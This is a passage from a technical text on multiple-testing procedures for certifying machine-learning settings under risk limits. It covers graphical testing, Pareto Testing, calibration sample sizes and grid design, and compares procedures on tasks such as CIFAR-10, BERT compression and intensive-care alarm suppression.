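Holm's procedure divides a freed share of the error budget equally among all remaining candidates. A developer may instead want to give it to the candidates most likely to pass next. Sequential graphical testing, which Bretz, Maurer, Brannath and Posch introduced for clinical trials in 2009, allows this. Angelopoulos and colleagues include it in LTT.

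Each candidate is a node in a graph. Before looking at the calibration data, the developer gives each node i an initial budget δᵢ, with all budgets adding up to δ. The developer also chooses a weight gᵢⱼ between 0 and 1 for each pair of nodes, which is the share of i's budget that goes to j if i passes. The weights leaving a node add up to at most 1. The procedure certifies any candidate i whose p-value is at most its current budget, removes it from the graph and updates the rest:

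δⱼ ← δⱼ + δᵢ gᵢⱼ

gₖⱼ ← (gₖⱼ + gₖᵢ gᵢⱼ) / (1 − gₖᵢ gᵢₖ)

It repeats this until no remaining candidate passes.

Suppose three candidates A, B and C have p-values of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.09, and δ = 0.10. The developer expects A to be the safest and sets budgets of 0.06 for A, 0.04 for B and 0 for C. A passes half its budget to B and half to C. B passes half to A and half to C. C passes on nothing.

| Stage | Budget of A | Budget of B | Budget of C | Result |
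|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0 | A passes |
| After certifying A | – | 0.07 | 0.03 | B passes |
| After certifying B | – | – | 0.10 | C passes |

When A leaves the graph, the weights are updated so that the half of B's budget directed to A is not lost. B's direct weight to C is 0.5, and the route through A adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The remaining 0.25 would return from A to B, and dividing by 1 − 0.25 corrects for this loop. The new weight from B to C is 0.75/0.75 = 1, so C receives all of B's 0.07.

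Bonferroni would test each candidate at 0.033 and certify only A. Holm's procedure would then test B at 0.05 and also certify only A. The graph does better here because the developer guessed the order correctly. If A had failed, B's budget would have stayed at 0.04 and C's at zero, so with the same p-values neither would have passed.

The proof resembles the one for Holm's procedure. Let bⱼ be the budget that bad candidate j would have if every good candidate had already passed. These budgets depend only on the graph and on which candidates are good, and they add up to at most δ. When the procedure certifies its first bad candidate, only good ones have left the graph. Budgets never shrink as more candidates pass, so this bad candidate's p-value is at most its bⱼ. By the union bound, the probability that any bad candidate has a p-value that small is at most the sum of the bⱼ, and therefore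 at most δ.

Several earlier procedures are special cases:

| Procedure | Initial budgets | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | δ/N for each candidate | None |
| Holm | δ/N for each candidate | 1/(N − 1) to every other candidate |
| Fixed-sequence testing | δ for the first candidate, 0 for the rest | 1 to the next candidate |
| Fallback | Shares of δ spread along the order | 1 to the next candidate |

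The fallback procedure improves on multi-start testing. Suppose the developer places ten starts at 1.00, 0.90, 0.80 and so on, each with an error budget of 0.01. Multi-start testing runs every scan at level 0.01. In the fallback procedure, a scan that starts at 1.00 and reaches 0.90 adds its budget to the one there, so testing continues at 0.02, then at 0.03 if the scan reaches 0.80. If a scan fails before it reaches the next start, that start still has its own 0.01.

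### Two thresholds on CIFAR-10

Angelopoulos and colleagues used these graphs to choose the two thresholds of a classifier like the one in the earlier example, which flags unusual inputs and returns sets of labels for the rest. They capped the share of normal images wrongly flagged at 5% and the share of unflagged images whose label sets miss the right answer at 1%, with δ = 0.1.

The classifier was trained on CIFAR-10. With 1,001 values for each threshold, the grid had just over a million pairs, and Bonferroni would have tested each at a level of about 0.0000001. The researchers compared three designs that start with cautious pairs, which flag few images and return large label sets:

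- The fallback graph gives each of the 1,001 flagging thresholds an equal budget of about 0.0001. For each one, testing moves from larger to smaller label sets. Further edges connect neighbouring flagging thresholds.
- The Hamming graph gives the whole budget to the most cautious pair and spreads it outward. A pair's budget is at most δ divided by its distance from that corner, so halfway across the grid it is about 0.0001.
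- The two-stage scan uses δ/2 to find the lowest flagging threshold that passes, and then δ/2 to find the smallest label sets that pass with it.

In the two-stage scan, the second-stage candidates depend on the result of the first stage, so the proof for a fixed order doesn't cover the scan without a further argument. The two graphs don't have this problem because they are fixed in advance.

The methods controlled both risks over 1,000 random splits, with 8,000 images for calibration and 2,000 for testing. The detector correctly flagged more than 99% of 10,000 shrunken ImageNet photographs as unusual. Other designs were more powerful than the Hamming graph.

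The researchers also report that graphical testing broke the limits in 10% of splits, exactly the accepted rate. This is weaker evidence than it looks because they measured the risks on only 2,000 images. A pair with a true miss rate of 0.8%, within the 1% limit, would exceed that limit in about 13% of test sets of this size.

### Learning an order from separate data

A graph is hard to design by hand when three parameters each affect several risks. Split fixed-sequence testing, also by Angelopoulos and colleagues, instead learns a path through the grid. The developer splits the calibration set in two and uses the first part to compute a p-value for each risk of each candidate. For each of a series of β values from 0 to 1, the developer selects the candidate whose p-values are all closest to β. The path therefore starts with candidates that look safe on every risk and moves toward those that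 come close to all the limits at once. The developer then runs fixed-sequence testing along this path on the second part. Because the second part was not used to choose the path, the order counts as fixed in advance.

Learning the path leaves fewer examples for testing. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on their system that finds, outlines and names objects, with 6,250 parameter combinations and 3,000 calibration images. With Bonferroni, the simple Hoeffding margin would be √(ln(62,500)/6,000), or 0.043. Using half the images to learn the path would give a margin of √(ln(10)/3,000), or 0.028, on the other 1,500. By this measure, learning the path gives a smaller margin as long as at least 21% of the images are left for testing. With 100 candidates, the threshold is a third.

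A smaller margin doesn't guarantee a better result, because the path may leave out the best combination or testing may stop before reaching it. In the experiment, split fixed-sequence testing kept all three risks within their limits, as Bonferroni did. The results are plots of the three risks, which don't show how much the two methods' combinations differed in usefulness.

A developer should split the data only once. Trying several random splits and keeping the one that certifies the best candidate is another form of selection, and the guarantee doesn't cover it. Splitting wastes data when there is a natural order, as in the running example, where the scan already reaches 0.69 with all 1,000 questions.

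### Pareto Testing

The path in split fixed-sequence testing depends only on the risks that have limits. Developers usually also want to minimise something else, such as computation. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) includes these objectives when choosing which candidates to test.

Suppose setting P of a model loses 3% accuracy at 40% of the full computing cost, while setting Q loses 4% at 55% of the cost. P dominates Q, because it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. Pareto Testing works as follows:

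1. Estimate all the objectives on the first part of the calibration set, including those without a limit, and keep only the candidates on the estimated frontier.
2. Order these candidates by their p-values on the first part, from smallest to largest. With several limits, use the largest p-value for each candidate.
3. Run fixed-sequence testing on the second part at level δ.
4. Among the certified candidates, choose the one that does best on the other objectives.

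Fixed-sequence testing doesn't divide δ among the candidates, so shortening the list doesn't make the tests less strict. Removing Q helps because testing it could end the scan before it reached a better candidate.

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues cite Holm's 1979 paper as the source of fixed-sequence testing, but Holm's procedure is different. It sorts the p-values used for testing, so it needs stricter levels.

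The researchers tested the method on BERT, a 12-layer language model from 2018, adapted to classify text. Three thresholds made the model faster by dropping unimportant words, stopping after an early layer and removing attention heads, the parts of each layer that relate words to one another. The grid had 18 × 20 × 18 = 6,480 combinations of thresholds. The controlled risk was the share of cases that the full model gets right and the faster one gets wrong, with δ = 0.1. The calibration sets had 3,400 to 10,000 examples, depending on the task.

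The comparison methods were split fixed-sequence testing and a three-dimensional version of the Hamming graph. The table shows the ratio of the full model's arithmetic operations to the selected model's, averaged over 10 random splits.

| Limit on accuracy loss | Task | Graph | Split fixed-sequence | Pareto Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | News topics (AG News) | 2.34 | 2.11 | 2.42 |
| 2.5% | Film reviews (IMDB) | 1.71 | 1.69 | 4.82 |
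| 2.5% | Does a passage answer a question? (QNLI) | 1.38 | 1.35 | 1.37 |
| 2.5% | Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 1.89 | 1.66 | 1.86 |
| 10% | News topics (AG News) | 3.12 | 2.80 | 3.65 |
| 10% | Film reviews (IMDB) | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.82 |
| 10% | Does a passage answer a question? (QNLI) | 1.99 | 1.89 | 2.02 |
| 10% | Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 2.71 | 2.69 | 2.86 |

Pareto Testing did at least as well as split fixed-sequence testing in every case. The gain was largest for film reviews at the strict limit, where Pareto Testing nearly tripled the speed-up. Elsewhere the graph was often close to Pareto Testing, and at the strict limit it was slightly ahead on two tasks. With only 10 splits, differences of one or two hundredths mean little.

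The advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers reversed the problem by limiting computation and minimising the accuracy loss. The three methods' accuracy losses were then usually within a percentage point of one another. The researchers also tried choosing, without a correction, the combination that needed the least computation while meeting the accuracy limit on the calibration data. This was faster, but the risk exceeded the limit in more than 10% of splits.

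Pareto Testing can also save computation, because an optimiser can search for the frontier without evaluating the whole grid. On the news task, the full grid takes 6,480 evaluations, but 50 gave reasonable results and more improved them. The risk guarantee holds even if the search is poor.

Farzaneh and Simeone applied Pareto Testing to a wireless network that had to limit the average delay of two classes of users. Over 100 calibration splits, Pareto Testing kept both delays within their limits. LTT that tested only one delay broke the other limit in 83% or 87% of runs, depending on which delay it tested. The developer therefore has to test every risk that matters. The experiment doesn't show that Pareto Testing is better than Bonferroni, which can also test both delays by using the larger of their two p-values.

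Much of the frontier is of no use to the developer because some candidates are safe but slow and others have almost no chance of meeting the limit. *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) therefore searches only a "region of interest", whose boundaries depend on the risk limits, δ and the amount of data. A fast statistical model predicts which candidates are worth evaluating. Skipping the others matters most when each candidate requires training a new network.

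### A reliability graph for prompts

Pareto Testing still tests all candidates in a single sequence, so one failure ends the test. Farzaneh and Simeone (2025), in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Selection via Hypothesis Testing on Reliability Graphs*, arrange the candidates on the frontier in a branching graph. An edge from one candidate to another means the first is expected to be more reliable. They build the graph from p-values computed on the first part of the data and from prior beliefs, such as that longer prompts for a language model tend to work better. They then test the candidates with *DAGGER* (2017), a procedure for hypotheses arranged in such a graph. If a candidate fails, testing skips all its descendants but continues on the other branches.

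In one experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct classified film reviews as positive or negative. The aim was to find the shortest prompt that met a 20% error limit, because longer prompts cost more. A larger Llama model wrote 100 candidate prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo judged which prompt in each pair was more likely to produce a right answer. The method used 1,000 examples to build the graph and 1,000 for testing, and it found shorter prompts than LTT and Pareto Testing over 100 splits.

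However, the guarantee is weaker, because the method controls the false discovery rate of the certified set, which is the expected share of certified prompts that exceed the risk limit. (The same term is also used for the share of wrong labels in a prediction set, as in the multi-label example.) Suppose a procedure certifies ten prompts, and three of them exceed the risk limit in 30% of calibration sets and none do in the rest. Its false discovery rate is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, which is within a 10% limit, but it certifies at least one bad prompt 30% of the time. If the bad prompts are the shortest, a developer who picks the shortest certified prompt deploys a bad one 30% of the time.

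This risk applies here because the graph is built on the assumption that shorter prompts are less reliable. Standard Pareto Testing controls the family-wise error rate, so the looser criterion, rather than the graph, may explain some of the difference in prompt length. A developer who needs the (α, δ) guarantee for a single deployed prompt could learn a graph on the first part of the data and run sequential graphical testing on the second.

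## How much calibration data each procedure needs

A safe candidate can fail its test because the calibration set is too small. With Bonferroni, the developer can always fix this by labelling more cases, and the number needed grows slowly with the size of the grid. Testing the candidates in a fixed order often needs fewer cases, but if the order is wrong, more data may not help.

### What extra candidates cost

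With the simple Hoeffding margin, a single candidate passes if its empirical risk is at least √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) below the limit. Bonferroni replaces δ with δ/N. To certify a candidate whose empirical risk is x below the limit, the developer therefore needs

n = ln(1/δ) / (2x²) cases for one candidate, and

n = ln(N/δ) / (2x²) cases for N candidates.

For x = 0.05 and δ = 0.10, this is 461 cases for one candidate, 1,382 for 100 and 1,843 for 1,000. The gap x cancels in the ratio between the two formulas:

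ln(N/δ) / ln(1/δ) = 1 + ln N / ln(1/δ).

At δ = 0.10, Bonferroni needs 3 times as much data as a single test for 100 candidates, 4 times as much for 1,000 and 7 times as much for a million. The ratio is smaller for a stricter δ because the single test itself then needs more data. At δ = 0.001, testing 100 candidates takes only 1.7 times as much data as testing one.

N and δ enter the formula only through N/δ, so doubling the failure probability δ has the same effect as halving the grid size N, and neither has much effect. When Syed and Yasaei raised δ from 0.05 to 0.10 in their study of heart alarms, the number of runs that produced a certificate rose by one or two in 5 of the 24 settings they compared and stayed the same in the other 19.

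The exact binomial test gives a simple formula for a candidate that makes no errors at all. Its p-value is (1 − α)^n, so the developer needs the smallest n for which

(1 − α)^n ≤ δ/N, or n ≥ ln(N/δ) / ln(1/(1 − α)).

The table shows this minimum for δ = 0.05.

| Candidates N | Limit 0.10 | Limit 0.05 | Limit 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 10 | 51 | 104 | 528 |
| 59 | 68 | 138 | 704 |
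| 100 | 73 | 149 | 757 |
| 885 | 93 | 191 | 974 |
| 1,000 | 94 | 194 | 986 |
| 1,000,000 | 160 | 328 | 1,673 |

The required number of cases grows logarithmically with the number of candidates because each additional case without an error multiplies the p-value by 1 − α. At α = 0.05, about 45 such cases divide the p-value by ten. A grid ten times as large needs p-values ten times as small, so it requires about 45 more cases. Going from 59 candidates to 885 requires 53 more.

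For selective risk, these numbers count only the accepted cases. If a threshold accepts one case in five, getting 191 accepted cases requires about 955 labelled ones. Real candidates also make some errors, which raises the requirement. Syed and Yasaei projected that, at a limit of 0.05, every run would produce a certificate with about 2,000 alarms for 59 candidates and 4,000 for 885. They based this on the scores they had observed, so another sample of the same size might not produce a certificate.

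### Candidates that make some errors

A developer who plans a calibration set also has to allow for bad luck, because a candidate with a true risk of 0.08 may have an empirical risk of 0.09 on the day. Let z(u) be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability u. By the normal approximation, a candidate with true risk r passes a test at level δ/N with probability 1 − β if

n ≈ [ ( z(δ/N)·√(α(1 − α)) + z(β)·√(r(1 − r)) ) / (α − r) ]².

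The table gives the result for a 90% chance of passing, with α = δ = 0.10. The numbers are rounded and are least accurate in the first row, where only a few errors are expected.

| True risk of the candidate | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 120 | 190 | 260 |
| 0.05 | 180 | 380 | 580 | 780 |
| 0.08 | 1,300 | 2,700 | 4,100 | 5,400 |
| 0.09 | 5,600 | 11,000 | 17,000 | 22,000 |

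When the risk is close to the limit, testing 100 candidates takes about 3 times as much data as testing one, and testing 1,000 takes about 4 times as much, as with Hoeffding. How far the risk is below the limit matters more than the number of candidates. A candidate with a true risk of 0.05 needs 780 cases on a grid of 1,000, while one with a true risk of 0.08 needs 1,300 even if it is the only candidate. A wide search can therefore be worth the extra data if it is likely to find a candidate well below the limit.

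*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026), which is about online experiments, points out that Bonferroni is the easiest correction to plan for. The developer puts the corrected test level into the usual sample-size formula and needs no further assumptions. Planning a scan is harder because its result also depends on every candidate earlier in the order.

No amount of data helps a candidate whose true risk is above the limit. Syed and Yasaei use this to diagnose an empty certified set. If the observed risk exceeds the limit, the problem is the model. If only the upper bound on the risk exceeds it, the developer probably needs more data.

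### What a scan pays instead

In a fixed-order scan, every test uses the full level δ, so the first column of the table applies for any grid size. But the scan reaches a candidate only if all the earlier ones pass. If twenty tests are independent and each passes with probability 0.95, all twenty pass with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

The developer can compensate for this with more data. The probability that a scan stops too early is at most the sum of the failure probabilities of the candidates on the way. For a 95% chance that all twenty independent candidates pass, each must pass about 99.7% of the time. If they all have a true risk of 0.05, this takes about 400 cases, compared with 220 for a 95% chance that a single candidate passes. Bonferroni over the same twenty candidates needs about 510 cases for a 95% chance that a particular one passes. Even in this unfavourable case, the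 number of cases a scan needs grows only logarithmically with the number of earlier candidates.

The effect is usually much smaller than this, partly because candidates far inside the limit almost never fail. With 1,000 questions and the exact test, which allows 87 wrong answers, a candidate with a true risk of 0.05 fails on fewer than one in a million calibration sets. At a true risk of 0.07 it fails about 2% of the time, and at 0.08 about 19%. So in practice, only the last few steps before the limit can stop the scan.

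Also, with nested thresholds, an error at one threshold is an error at every less cautious one. In the running example, if 0.69 passes, all the more cautious thresholds pass too, so the scan is as likely to certify 0.69 as a test of 0.69 alone, however many thresholds come before it.

Selective risk is less favourable because the most cautious thresholds may accept too few cases to pass. Syed and Yasaei found that the lowest threshold on their grid suppressed no alarms in 15 of 18 runs. A scan that starts there stops at once, even though later thresholds suppress hundreds of alarms.

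### Two risk curves with the same numbers

Suppose a developer has ten candidates, 1,000 calibration questions and α = δ = 0.10. With the exact test, a candidate passes with at most 87 wrong answers in a scan at the full level of 0.10, and with at most 78 under Bonferroni, which tests each candidate at level 0.01.

In one family, the candidates are confidence thresholds, and the number of wrong answers falls steadily as the threshold becomes more cautious. In the other, the candidates are numbers of reasoning steps a model takes before it answers. Too few or too many steps lead to mistakes, so the risk is V-shaped, with its safe region in the middle. The developer guesses that more steps are safer and starts the scan at ten steps. Both families have the same invented error counts, in a different order.

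| Position in the scan | Wrong answers, steady curve | Scan | Bonferroni | Steps | Wrong answers, V-shaped curve | Scan | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | yes | yes | 10 | 140 | no | no |
| 2 | 35 | yes | yes | 9 | 96 | no | no |
| 3 | 52 | yes | yes | 8 | 76 | no | yes |
| 4 | 64 | yes | yes | 7 | 52 | no | yes |
| 5 | 76 | yes | yes | 6 | 21 | no | yes |
| 6 | 84 | yes | no | 5 | 35 | no | yes |
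| 7 | 96 | no | no | 4 | 64 | no | yes |
| 8 | 118 | no | no | 3 | 84 | no | no |
| 9 | 140 | no | no | 2 | 118 | no | no |
| 10 | 165 | no | no | 1 | 165 | no | no |

On the steady curve, the scan certifies six candidates and Bonferroni certifies five. The developer wants the least cautious of the six, which has 84 wrong answers, but Bonferroni does not certify it. Bonferroni would need about 2,000 questions to certify it at the same error rate.

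On the V-shaped curve, the scan stops at its first test and certifies nothing. Bonferroni ignores the order, so it certifies the same five error counts as before, and the developer can deploy the model with four reasoning steps. More data doesn't help the scan. With 10,000 questions and the same error rates, ten steps would give 1,400 wrong answers and fail the test even more clearly. Bonferroni would also certify three steps with that many questions.

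The developer could have certified as many candidates on this curve as on the steady one if they had guessed in advance that six steps would be best and tested outward from there, in the order 6, 5, 7, 4, 8, 3, 9. This scan passes six candidates and stops at nine steps.

A developer who doesn't know which curve to expect can run both procedures and keep the better result, but the guarantee holds only if the two share the failure probability δ. With δ/2 for each, the scan allows 84 wrong answers and Bonferroni allows 75. On the steady curve, the scan still certifies all six candidates. On the V-shaped curve, the only candidate Bonferroni no longer certifies is the one with 76 wrong answers. Running both loses little because halving δ barely changes either test.

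Testing orders that look obvious can fail in practice. *Faster Block-Diffusion Serving with Distribution-Free Risk Guarantees* (2026) selects settings for language models that generate text in blocks. In its experiments, the configurations with an accept threshold of 0.99 were both slower and riskier than the reference configuration. The paper therefore uses Holm's procedure as its main method, reports a scan only as a secondary one, and never combines selections from the two at the same limit.

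### How fine the grid should be

A finer grid is more likely to contain a candidate close to the limit, but with Bonferroni it also makes every test stricter, so the best grid size balances these two effects.

Suppose the risk changes by s in total along the grid, in N equal steps of s/N. The best candidate that can pass is then on average about half a step, s/(2N), below the highest risk that the test allows. The Hoeffding margin adds √(ln(N/δ)/(2n)). The sum of the two is how far below the limit the selected candidate's empirical risk will typically be:

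s/(2N) + √(ln(N/δ)/(2n)).

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

N = s·√(2n·ln(N/δ)).

For s = 0.3 and δ = 0.10, the best grid size is about 32 candidates when n = 1,000 and about 112 when n = 10,000, so it grows roughly with the square root of the calibration set size. The table below compares several grid sizes for 1,000 cases and a limit of 0.10, and includes the exact test.

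| Candidates N | Half a step | Hoeffding margin | Total | Exact test margin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.044 | 0.074 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.048 | 0.063 | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| 20 | 0.008 | 0.051 | 0.059 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.031 |
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

Any grid size from about 20 to 100 does nearly as well as the best one. A grid of 1,000 does better than a grid of 5, so a developer who is unsure should mainly avoid very coarse grids.

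This changes when few cases count toward the test. With n such cases, the exact p-value is at least (1 − α)^n even if there are no errors, so a candidate cannot pass if the grid size N is larger than δ/(1 − α)^n. At α = δ = 0.10, a threshold with 50 accepted answers cannot be certified if the grid has 20 or more candidates. With 100 accepted answers, the grid can have up to about 3,700. A fine grid can therefore do much more harm for selective risk, as Syed and Yasaei found with their alarms.

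*Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different kind of test, which computes one p-value for each of several random orderings and corrects for their number. With Bonferroni, power rose steeply with the number of orderings, peaked at a moderate number and then declined slowly. The decline disappeared when the threshold came from the bootstrap, a resampling method that accounts for correlation between the p-values. Bootstrap thresholds are generally approximate, however, so they would not give risk control an exact guarantee.

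The grid grows faster when there are several parameters. Two thresholds with 20 steps each give 400 pairs, and Bonferroni at δ = 0.10 then needs 3.6 times as much data as a single test. *HyPAC* (2026), which divides annotation work between language models and people, avoids this correction because its risk is monotone in both thresholds. It starts with the largest thresholds, which cost least, and stops at the first pair that passes.

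Monotone risk alone doesn't justify testing every pair of thresholds at the full level δ. Neither (0.3, 0.7) nor (0.7, 0.3) is more cautious than the other, so there can be several unsafe pairs just beyond the limit instead of a single first one, and each could falsely pass. On a grid with K steps per threshold, there are at most K such pairs. If the loss is monotone in both thresholds on every case, and the bound never rises when losses fall, an unsafe pair can be certified only if at least one of these passes, so testing every pair at level δ/K is enough. For 20 steps, this takes 2.3 times as much data as a single test, compared with 3.6 times for a Bonferroni correction over all 400 pairs.

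### A simulation with V-shaped risk

Angelopoulos and colleagues compared several procedures, including Bonferroni, on their simulated V-shaped risk, with 1,000 evenly spaced candidates, 5,000 calibration cases and δ = 0.10. Each case has a loss for every candidate. To make neighbouring losses similar, they generated noise in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus a fresh random term. They then added a V-shaped curve and converted the result to a loss between 0 and 1. The average loss is lowest near the middle of the grid, where it is below the limit.

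All the tests use Hoeffding–Bentkus p-values. The comparison also includes a uniform bound, which must hold at all candidates at once. The table gives the largest candidate that each method selects, so a higher number means a less conservative method. The first method takes the largest candidate whose empirical risk is below the limit and has no risk guarantee.

| Risk limit | Empirical risk below the limit | Fixed-sequence testing | Bonferroni | Uniform bound |
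|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.61 | none | none | none |
| 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.53 | none | none |
| 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.56 | none |

Bonferroni tests each candidate at level 0.0001. At a risk limit of 0.10, a candidate needs an empirical risk of about 0.084 or less to pass, compared with about 0.092 for a test at the full level. Bonferroni and fixed-sequence testing gave different results only at a limit of 0.15, where fixed-sequence testing certified candidates and Bonferroni certified none. At 0.20 they reached the same point.

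At either end of the grid, the first setting a scan tested would have had a risk above the limit. The fixed-sequence results therefore require at least one start inside the safe region, which the developer can get by knowing roughly where the V-shaped risk curve is lowest or by using several starts. The results don't measure how a scan performs when the developer chooses the wrong end.

The three rows also can't describe a single risk curve with 5,000 cases. If they did, the candidates near 0.61 would have an empirical risk of about 0.10. At a limit of 0.15, their p-values would be below 10⁻²³, and Bonferroni would certify them. Either each limit had its own curve, with a minimum just below that limit, or the simulation used fewer cases. The rows therefore don't show how much a developer gains by loosening the limit for one family.

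The simulated candidates are also less correlated than real thresholds. In the simulation, the correlation of the noise falls to 0.39 after nine steps along the grid. In the running example, the model gives 87 wrong answers at threshold 0.69 and the same 87 plus 31 more at 0.60, so the correlation between the two losses is 0.84. With real thresholds, Bonferroni would waste more of its failure probability than in the simulation, and a scan from a good starting point would be less likely to stop early.

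## Measured comparisons on real tasks

The best procedure differs between studies, usually because each test could use a different number of calibration cases.

### Labels for photographs

The earliest comparison, by Angelopoulos and colleagues in the Learn then Test paper, used a classifier that estimates the probability that each of 80 kinds of object appears in a photograph from MS COCO. The system returns every label whose probability reaches a threshold. The risk is the false discovery rate, the average share of returned labels that are wrong, and the limit was 20% with δ = 0.1. The grid had 1,001 thresholds from 0 to 1. Each of 100 random splits had 4,000 images for calibration and 1,000 for testing.

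A system can keep this risk low by returning few labels, so the researchers compared how many labels each procedure returned while staying within the risk limit. A uniform bound performed poorly. Across their experiments, fixed-sequence testing brought "large power improvements" over Bonferroni.

The size of the gap follows from the test levels, which are about 0.0001 per threshold for Bonferroni and 0.1 for the scan. With 4,000 images and Hoeffding–Bentkus p-values, Bonferroni certifies thresholds with an observed false discovery rate of up to about 17.5%, while the scan certifies them up to about 18.9%. The scan's extra labels come from that difference of 1.4 percentage points.

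The uniform bound was also weak in two tasks where the model could decline to make a prediction. One was ImageNet classification, with a 15% limit on the error rate among the images it classified. The other used a survey of household medical spending, with 3,946 calibration cases. There, the model declined when its estimated error was large.

The COCO task is close to ideal for a scan. The false discovery rate is nearly monotone, so the order in which to test thresholds is obvious, and every threshold is tested on all 4,000 images.

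### Alarms in intensive care

The heart alarms that Syed and Yasaei studied are a much less favourable case. They used VTaC, a public collection of 5,037 alarms from monitors in three US hospitals. The alarms are for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal, and experts judged 1,441 of them (28.6%) to be genuine. A neural network estimates the probability that an alarm is genuine and scores the reliability of the signals. The system suppresses an alarm if the probability is low enough and the reliability high enough.

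The researchers divided the alarms into five folds and trained the network with three random seeds on each, which gave 15 runs. In each run they kept about 1,000 alarms for evaluation and about 1,555 for calibration. The main limit was again 5% with δ = 0.05, and the full grid had 885 policies.

When all the calibration alarms were used for both selection and certification, the full grid suppressed 37.7% of false alarms on average, counting runs without a certificate as zero. The 59 probability thresholds alone suppressed 57.3%. At a limit of 10%, both grids yielded a certified policy in every run and suppressed almost the same share, 87.6% for the full grid and 88.9% for the thresholds.

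The limit applies to the share of suppressed alarms that are genuine, but a clinician may care more about the share of genuine alarms that the system suppresses. Over the three seeds, the full grid's policies suppressed 105 of 4,323 genuine alarms (2.4%) at the 5% limit and 690 (16.0%) at the 10% limit.

In a stricter check, the researchers split the calibration alarms into a selection half and a certification half. They chose one policy that passed the Bonferroni-corrected test on the selection half, then tested it on the certification half at the full level. They repeated this for grids of different sizes.

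| Grid (probability × reliability thresholds) | Candidates | Runs certified, 5% limit | False alarms suppressed | Runs certified, 10% limit | False alarms suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 1 | 3 | 1 of 15 | 4.9% | 5 of 15 | 27.4% |
| 8 × 1 | 8 | 6 of 15 | 16.9% | 10 of 15 | 53.3% |
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 0 of 15 | 0% | 7 of 15 | 39.4% |
| 30 × 1 | 30 | 7 of 15 | 21.4% | 12 of 15 | 67.4% |
| 12 × 3 | 36 | 3 of 15 | 10.0% | 12 of 15 | 66.3% |
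| 59 × 1 | 59 | 6 of 15 | 19.9% | 12 of 15 | 67.6% |
| 12 × 5 | 60 | 2 of 15 | 8.0% | 12 of 15 | 66.1% |
| 59 × 5 | 295 | 3 of 15 | 10.4% | 12 of 15 | 63.3% |
| 59 × 15 | 885 | 1 of 15 | 3.9% | 12 of 15 | 62.7% |
| Chosen on the selection half | 3 to 59 | 8 of 15 | 28.7% | 10 of 15 | 56.3% |

At the 5% limit, a grid of 3 was too coarse and a grid of 885 too fine, as the theory of grid size predicts. Among grids of similar size, those with only probability thresholds did better than those that also used reliability thresholds. The rule in the last row uses only the selection half and picks the grid whose best passing policy suppresses the most false alarms.

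This rule had 8 certified runs, against 7 for the best fixed grid and 1 for the full grid, so comparing it only with the full grid overstates what it adds. At the 10% limit, the rule did worse than every grid of 30 or more candidates, probably because it favours policies that suppress the most alarms. Those policies tend to be close to the limit and so fail more often on new data. The researchers call the finding exploratory because they devised the rule after seeing the full grid do badly.

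The split design also makes large grids look worse than necessary. The guarantee depends only on the test on the certification half, which examines one policy that the researchers fixed without seeing that half. The correction on the selection half only screens policies, so a developer could use a looser screen, such as requiring an observed risk at least one percentage point below the limit, without losing the guarantee.

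Syed and Yasaei also measured what happens without a correction, using the 59 probability thresholds, all the calibration alarms and the 5% limit.

| Rule for choosing the threshold | Runs with a policy | Runs within the limit on evaluation alarms | False alarms suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed risk within the limit | 15 | 5 of 15 | 82.8% |
| Exact bound within the limit, no correction | 14 | 11 of 14 | 71.7% |
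| Exact bound with Bonferroni | 14 | 14 of 14 | 57.3% |

The exact bound without a correction broke the limit in 3 of 14 runs, which is weak evidence that it fails too often. The evaluation risk in each run is estimated from roughly 550 suppressed alarms, and a policy with a true risk of 4% would show more than 5% on a sample of that size over 10% of the time. The runs also share one dataset. The observed risk without a correction broke the limit in 10 of 15 runs, which is too many to explain this way.

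Holm's procedure gave almost no improvement over Bonferroni. Across 432 combinations of run and setting, it never produced a certificate where Bonferroni had none, and it raised the share of suppressed false alarms by at most 0.87 percentage points.

### Why the alarm study did not use a scan

Raising the probability threshold only adds alarms to the suppressed set, so the thresholds have a natural order. An earlier version of the study scanned upward from the lowest threshold and certified no threshold in any of 45 combinations of fold and limit.

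The researchers traced this to the start of the scan. They looked at 18 runs, the 15 above and three more on the data split published by VTaC's creators. In 15 of the 18, the lowest threshold suppressed no alarms, so the scan failed its first step at any level. In one more, the lowest threshold suppressed 32 alarms, but the exact test needs at least 59 without an error to certify a 5% limit at δ = 0.05. An upward scan therefore could not succeed in 16 of the 18 runs, however good the network was.

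With the Bonferroni correction, some thresholds passed in 17 of the 18 runs, and in each of those runs the passing thresholds were consecutive on the grid. They included the lowest threshold in only one run and the highest in none. A scan that started at one of the passing thresholds could have certified policies without a correction, but the developer would have to choose that starting point without using the calibration labels.

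Syed and Yasaei did not run, or make any claim about, a scan downward from the highest threshold at the full level. Their other results suggest that its outcome would have depended on the run. In the 15 main runs, the policies that passed at a 10% limit had an average risk of about 7%, so a downward scan with a 5% limit would probably have failed its first test. In the three runs on the published split, the policies that passed at 10% used thresholds at the top of the grid, and their average risk on test alarms was about 3.8%. A downward scan might have passed its first test there, at the threshold that suppresses the most alarms.

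### Answers to mathematics problems

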